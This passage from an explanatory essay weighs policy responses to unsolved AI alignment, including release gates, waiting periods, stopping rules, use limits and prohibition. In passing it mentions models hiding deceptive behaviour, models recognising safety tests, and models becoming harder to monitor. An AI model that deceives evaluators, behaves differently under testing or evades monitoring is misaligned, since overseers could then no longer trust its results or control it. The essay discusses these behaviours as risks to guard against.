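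| Gate | A developer can meet the conditions | The gate becomes a ban, or managers weaken the conditions |
| Waiting period | Researchers will find a fix before it ends | Work resumes with the problem unsolved |
| Joint project | Pooled effort will produce a solution | One organisation has the same problem and fewer independent attempts |

A safety team that cannot fix a problem can still be useful if it can stop a release. Otherwise, its repeated warnings may come to seem normal, as the damage to the space shuttle's seals did. A gate is safer in principle because work stops by default when a developer cannot meet the conditions, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to conclude that the conditions were too strict.

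Waiting periods depend most directly on how long the research takes. Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models, so it would take four to six generations to gain one extra year. Models would become more capable over those generations, so researchers would get much of the extra time only after the problem had become harder. If alignment turns out to be difficult, his proposal to let the government block a model when safeguards fall behind is therefore more important than the wait.

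Emergency shutdowns and controls on computing power limit what people build or run, so they do not depend on solving alignment. However, somebody must notice the danger in time for them to work.

### Plans for an unsolved problem

AI companies can prepare for failure by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, recommends that they write down the conditions under which they would stop racing, with a plan for doing so. A company that stopped racing could stay open and work on making its existing models more reliable instead of making its models more capable. Saunders eventually resigned, partly because OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the group that advised on whether a model was safe enough to release.

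A useful stopping rule needs a measurement, a deadline, an independent judge and a definite consequence. For example, outside evaluators might hide deceptive behaviour in 50 test models. If the company's methods detected it in fewer than 45 by the end of 2027, the company would have to stop training more capable models. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible has no such test. Even a precise rule would cover only the kinds of deception evaluators know how to create. A company could also rewrite a voluntary rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, more easily than it could drop a legal requirement.

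Governments could instead forbid further progress until developers show that it is safe. Saunders ranks mathematical proof, which is unavailable for AI, as the best evidence, followed by a theory that allows precise calculation, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept, then extensive testing. Fixing a particular behaviour without explaining its cause ranks near the bottom, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists could calculate that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no theory that would support a comparable calculation.

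The main difficulty is choosing a standard that is strict but possible to meet. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely. Scientists might never agree, even about a method that works. But a weaker standard could let a developer proceed based on tests that its model had learned to recognise.

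Limits on use let people benefit from a model they do not fully trust. Anthropic gives organisations that pass its checks access to Mythos 5.2, while the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks. Developers can also restrict which files, websites and tools an AI agent can reach, and use other systems to monitor it. This approach works only if the limits hold, which is less certain given AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor. The limits also make a model less useful, so customers will press companies to relax them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version, though Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

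Prohibition relies least on a technical solution, because it would protect people even if nobody ever solved alignment, provided governments could enforce the ban. But it would also postpone the benefits of more capable AI, which Amodei expects to include cures for most major diseases. He considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, while Scher and colleagues accept its drawbacks.

The two sides also disagree about what researchers could learn during a halt. Researchers could keep studying existing models and developing theories like those Christiano's centre is working on. But if the hardest problems appear only in superhuman systems, as Leike expects, researchers would have to solve them without a real example to study. A prohibition meant to end once alignment is solved could then last indefinitely, and governments would have to keep enforcing it as computing became cheaper.
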